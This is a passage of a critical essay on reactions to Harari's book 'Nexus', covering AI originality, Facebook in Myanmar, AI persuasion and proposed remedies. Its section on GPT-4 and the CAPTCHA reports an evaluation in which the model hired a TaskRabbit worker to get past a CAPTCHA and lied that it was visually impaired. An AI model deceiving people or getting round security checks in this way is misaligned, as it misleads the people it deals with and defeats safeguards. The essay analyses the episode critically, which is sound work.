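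## Disputes over the AI claims and the remedies

Harari had some well-known supporters among people who work in AI, but the best known of them were writing for the book's cover.

### Responses from people in AI

The paperback opens with endorsements from three such people. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, thinks Harari makes "a compelling case" that information networks have always been the main force shaping human societies. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google in China, praises his "deep understanding of the age of artificial intelligence". Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in facial-analysis software, expects the book to challenge readers' core beliefs about technology.

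None of the endorsers takes a side on the disputed points, such as whether an algorithm can be an agent. Suleyman is the most specific, and the claim he supports is about history. The endorsements show that prominent people in AI thought the subject urgent and Harari worth reading, but they are poor evidence that he is right about the technology.

Independent assessments by specialists are harder to find. The publisher's short extract from *Science* does not show which claims the reviewer accepted. In *Review of "Nexus"* in *AI & Society*, Konch (2025) calls the book "timely and incisive" and finds Harari cautiously optimistic. Few technical researchers seem to have reviewed the book under their own names.

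The most useful comments on the technology come from people in neighbouring fields. The mathematician Arianrhod points out that Harari leaves out technical breakthroughs in understanding AI and recent proposals for guardrails, and that he doesn't use mathematics to make AI less mysterious. In *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"* (2025), Tom Johnson, who writes software documentation, argues at greater length against the idea of an alien intelligence. He says that if AI systems were complete black boxes, developers could not keep improving them from one version to the next.

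That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer can improve a model by trial and error without knowing why it gave a particular answer, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The omission Arianrhod points out matters more, because Harari's warnings depend on how far people can come to understand these systems, and he says little about attempts to understand them.

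### Whether AI has new ideas

Harari's central claim about AI is that it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. The headline of Gardels's interview describes AI as "not a tool, but an alien agent". Fox accepted the claim in The Observer, but Poole did not, denying in The Guardian that any chatbot had yet produced a new idea.

Two years later, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem in quantum computing. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies appreciably, at least one variable should have an *influence* of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*, however many variables there are. A variable's influence is roughly how much the polynomial's value changes on average when that variable flips.

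Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for computing. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that it answers yes. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat until the value hardly varies, which gives the quantum computer's likely answer. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't use vastly fewer readings than an ordinary computer on most inputs.

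Researchers had proved many special cases of the conjecture since Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), says the full proof came from a research system that PSI built around a non-public Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks each logical step, has certified the proof, and human experts have gone through and understood it.

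This is a new idea by any ordinary standard, so Poole's denial no longer holds for AI in general, though it may have been true of the chatbots of 2024. The words "by itself" are harder to defend, because people posed the conjecture, and people at the startup built the system and led the effort. Aaronson does not know how much the startup's own software contributed beyond the model. But mathematicians often work on problems posed by others, using methods they learned from others, and are still credited with having ideas.

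The proof fits less well with Harari's picture of an intelligence that people cannot follow. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four main steps and relates each to earlier work by human mathematicians. This partly supports Johnson, who calls language models "aggregate human" because they learn from human writing. Johnson also asks how artists can accuse AI of copying them if its output is alien. Harari can reply that AlphaGo's most famous move baffled expert players, but a system can evidently produce something new that people then come to understand.

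A mathematical proof is little evidence of whether AI can produce original art, since no proof checker like Lean can verify that a novel is good. Ball worries about "slop", automatically produced material that holds people's attention without any deeper meaning, and jokes that *Nexus* itself shows how far AI has to go to match human ingenuity. Slop can be new in that nobody has written those exact sentences before, so critics of AI art need a stricter test than novelty.

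### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari treats the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, as an early case of AI acting in history. In Doria's summary, Facebook's algorithms did more than pass hatred between people, because they chose which posts to amplify. Harari does not think the algorithms were conscious or needed to be. Fox found the example strong.

Ball writes that experts generally think misinformation on Facebook played a smaller part in the massacres than Harari suggests. He also objects that Facebook's managers were unwilling to change the recommendation engine or hire enough moderators, which were human decisions. Ball thinks Harari then builds "entire dystopian futures" on this one case. Johnson calls the case an outlier from before the AI boom and notes that Myanmar's military was using the site to stir up hatred.

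Harari acknowledges the human failures, reporting that Facebook relied on a single Burmese speaker to cover millions of users and that an attempt to delete a hateful word also removed harmless posts about chairs. He claims that the managers set the goal of keeping people engaged, and the algorithm learned that outrage would achieve it. Similarly, if a newspaper owner told an editor to sell more copies and the editor started printing lies about a minority, we would blame the owner but still say that the editor chose the stories.

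Ball's second objection shows that Facebook was responsible, but the algorithm could still have made choices. His first objection is more damaging to Harari's argument. If local politicians, soldiers and preachers would have spread the same hatred nearly as far without the recommendations, then the algorithm's choices changed little, and Myanmar cannot be the turning point that Harari describes.

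Harari also warns about badly chosen goals, retelling the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips destroys humanity in the process. Reason's reviewer replies that nobody gives a product a single goal and releases it untested, and that self-driving cars don't shoot off in a straight line at top speed. This is true of cars, because a crash is immediate and obvious. Facebook's ranking system is a better comparison, because a firm can test such a system thoroughly, find that it meets its target, and still not notice the harm. In a passage that Arianrhod quotes, Harari complains that the algorithms reduced hate, love and joy to one category, "engagement", and ranked an hour of lies above ten minutes of truth.

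### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Robinson (2026), reviewing *Nexus* for Philosophy Now, retells Harari's story about GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI had GPT-4 try to get past a CAPTCHA to find out what the model might do. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it sought help on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari's point is that nobody had programmed it to lie, though he adds that "goal" is an awkward word for something without desires.

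The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that evaluated GPT-4 before its release, ran the test, and its records make the model look much less resourceful. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post that cites the group's own TaskRabbit document, reports that the evaluators initially instructed the model to get a human to create an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, and send back the login details. They also gave the model a debit card with $250 on it. On this account, the idea of recruiting a person came from the evaluators rather than GPT-4.

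The evaluators also helped the model. In the log published by the Alignment Research Center, the model encountered another CAPTCHA while logging in to 2Captcha and generated a plan to give it to "another instance of myself", which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that line of reasoning and wrote a new one, which directed the model back to the TaskRabbit worker.

The claim that GPT-4 lied is better supported. In the published steps, which Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces, the evaluators prompted the model to reason out loud, and it concluded that it should not reveal it was a robot and should "make up an excuse". Nothing in those steps tells it to deceive anyone. The test therefore showed that GPT-4 would invent a lie when telling the truth could keep it from completing its task. That is worrying, but it falls far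 short of showing that a machine devised and carried out its own plan for getting round a security check. Konch and Arianrhod both repeat the story without mentioning the help GPT-4 received.

### Whether machines can persuade a whole society

Harari fears that bots will befriend people and then change their minds. Reason's reviewer quotes his claim that computers would not need killer robots because they "could manipulate human beings to pull the trigger". The reviewer thinks Harari jumps from the fact that some people believe in QAnon to the conclusion that almost everyone will soon believe whatever an AI invents. The reviewer argues that QAnon mostly attracted Americans who were already inclined towards wild conspiracy theories, that beliefs are generally harder to change than intellectuals suppose, and that AI might equally sharpen what people already think.

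The reviewer names no study and instead asks readers whether they feel easily influenced. This is weak evidence, because people who have been manipulated rarely realize it. Harari does cite research. According to Robinson, people in one study were good at spotting disinformation written by humans but fell for disinformation written by AI. However, people can fail to spot a false statement without changing their politics because of it.

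In a better test, researchers would randomly assign thousands of people to discuss a political question with a bot, with another person or not at all, then ask for their opinions again some weeks later. Even that might not capture the effect of a friendship that a bot builds over months, which is what worries Harari most.

The two sides are also arguing about different amounts of persuasion. Reason's reviewer is right that Harari has not shown AI could persuade nearly everyone. But a campaign that moves one voter in a hundred can decide a close election, and a small group of believers can do a lot of damage. Bots would require only that much persuasion to make democratic debate unmanageable, which is Harari's milder fear.

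### Two meanings of the Silicon Curtain

Harari uses the term "Silicon Curtain" for two divides, but reviewers each tended to notice only one. Duncan writes about the curtain between people and algorithms, which shuts people out of their own conversations about how to live and govern themselves, while Poole reads it as geopolitical.

Harari's chapter on the subject is closer to Poole's reading. In Doria's summary, the curtain runs through phones, chips, servers and software, and separates a Chinese sphere from an American one. Harari also warns of "data colonialism", in which poorer countries supply raw data, as colonies once supplied cotton and rubber, and buy back the finished algorithms.

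The two curtains call for different responses. A court that can order a bank to explain why its software refused a loan has no power to make two superpowers share chips. The two divisions also make each other worse. A government that thinks it is in a race has reason to hide its systems from outside inspectors and to use them before anyone understands them. Harari would have been clearer if he had named the two divisions separately and explained this connection.

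### The remedies

Doria lists several principles that Harari proposes for democracies, in addition to a ban on bots that pose as people. Information about a person should be used mainly for that person's benefit. No single institution should hold all the data. If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens should be able to inspect them in return. Automated systems should leave people room to change and to rest.

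Duncan thinks the advice may sound like common sense but is valuable from someone with so many readers. Duncan also picks out Harari's most hopeful example, email spam. By 2015 Google could say that Gmail blocked 99.9 per cent of it, and Harari concludes that technology giants can usually design better algorithms when they want to. The example may be too hopeful, because Google and its users both wanted less spam, whereas a company that sells advertising may lose money if it shows people less of what enrages them. This is a good argument for regulation, since such companies lack the motive to design better algorithms.

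Fox was content with the book as a call to action, but Reason's reviewer found the proposals "strangely muted" for a writer who thinks civilisation is at risk, and noted that platforms' earlier attempts to judge what is true had gone badly. The proposals are mild compared with the danger Harari describes. His ban on fake people is probably the easiest to defend, since it restricts no person's opinions, and it would have made GPT-4's answer to the TaskRabbit worker illegal. But it would not stop recommendation algorithms from spreading what real people write. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign operators without asking everyone online to prove they are human, and honest users would then lose some privacy.

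Harari puts more weight on institutions that can find and repair errors. Johnson raises the most original objection here, that software companies already work this way. In agile development, a team releases a small change every couple of weeks, collects complaints and adjusts the next version. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a cooler manner, users protested, and the company restored the warmth in version 5.1. Johnson compares this to the article of the United States Constitution that allows amendments.

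User feedback corrects many faults, and Harari should have discussed it, but it corrects only what users dislike. Facebook's ranking system was responding to feedback, in the form of clicks and shares, which is how it learned to promote outrage. Content that other users enjoyed harmed the Rohingya. A court or a newspaper can object on behalf of people who are not customers and say that the company is pursuing the wrong goal, which a fortnightly release cycle is not designed to do.

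In one of Johnson's everyday examples, Johnson ran comments on an important strategy document at work past Google's Gemini before sharing them, and it helped tone down the more pointed ones. Johnson counts this as self-correction, and it may well have helped office relations. But if everyone in an organisation did this, the organisation might hear fewer of the blunt objections it needs.

### The 2025 afterword

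In March 2025, Harari wrote an afterword of about a dozen pages for the paperback, which Penguin's New Zealand site lists as published six months later. Doria summarises the afterword at some length and mentions no reply to any reviewer. The afterword mostly updates the book, describing chatbots that interpret scripture for meditators, officers who consult AI about targets, and Donald Trump's return to office with an administration that Harari considers hostile to regulation.

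It does shift the emphasis in ways that help Harari against some of his critics. The main danger is now the "AI bureaucrat", a narrow system that refuses an insurance claim, ranks job applicants or decides who sees a post. Such a system does not need to persuade anyone, so Reason's point about stubborn beliefs does not apply. Harari also describes social media algorithms as narrow agents inside large corporate bureaucracies. This is closer to Ball's view of Myanmar, because a bureaucracy has managers who can be held to account.

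The afterword ends with a paradox that Harari also presented to audiences that month. In Keio University's report of a *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, he recalls asking AI developers why they are in such a hurry. They answer that they can't trust their competitors to slow down, but when he asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are building, they say yes. Harari finds this absurd because humans have thousands of years of experience learning to trust one another and almost none with AI.

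A developer could answer that a laboratory can test and retrain its own model, but not a rival company or a foreign government. This is reasonable if the tests are good enough to catch a model that deceives its testers. Harari advises rebuilding trust between people first, but the afterword, as Doria summarises it, does not explain how competitors could check that the others had slowed down.
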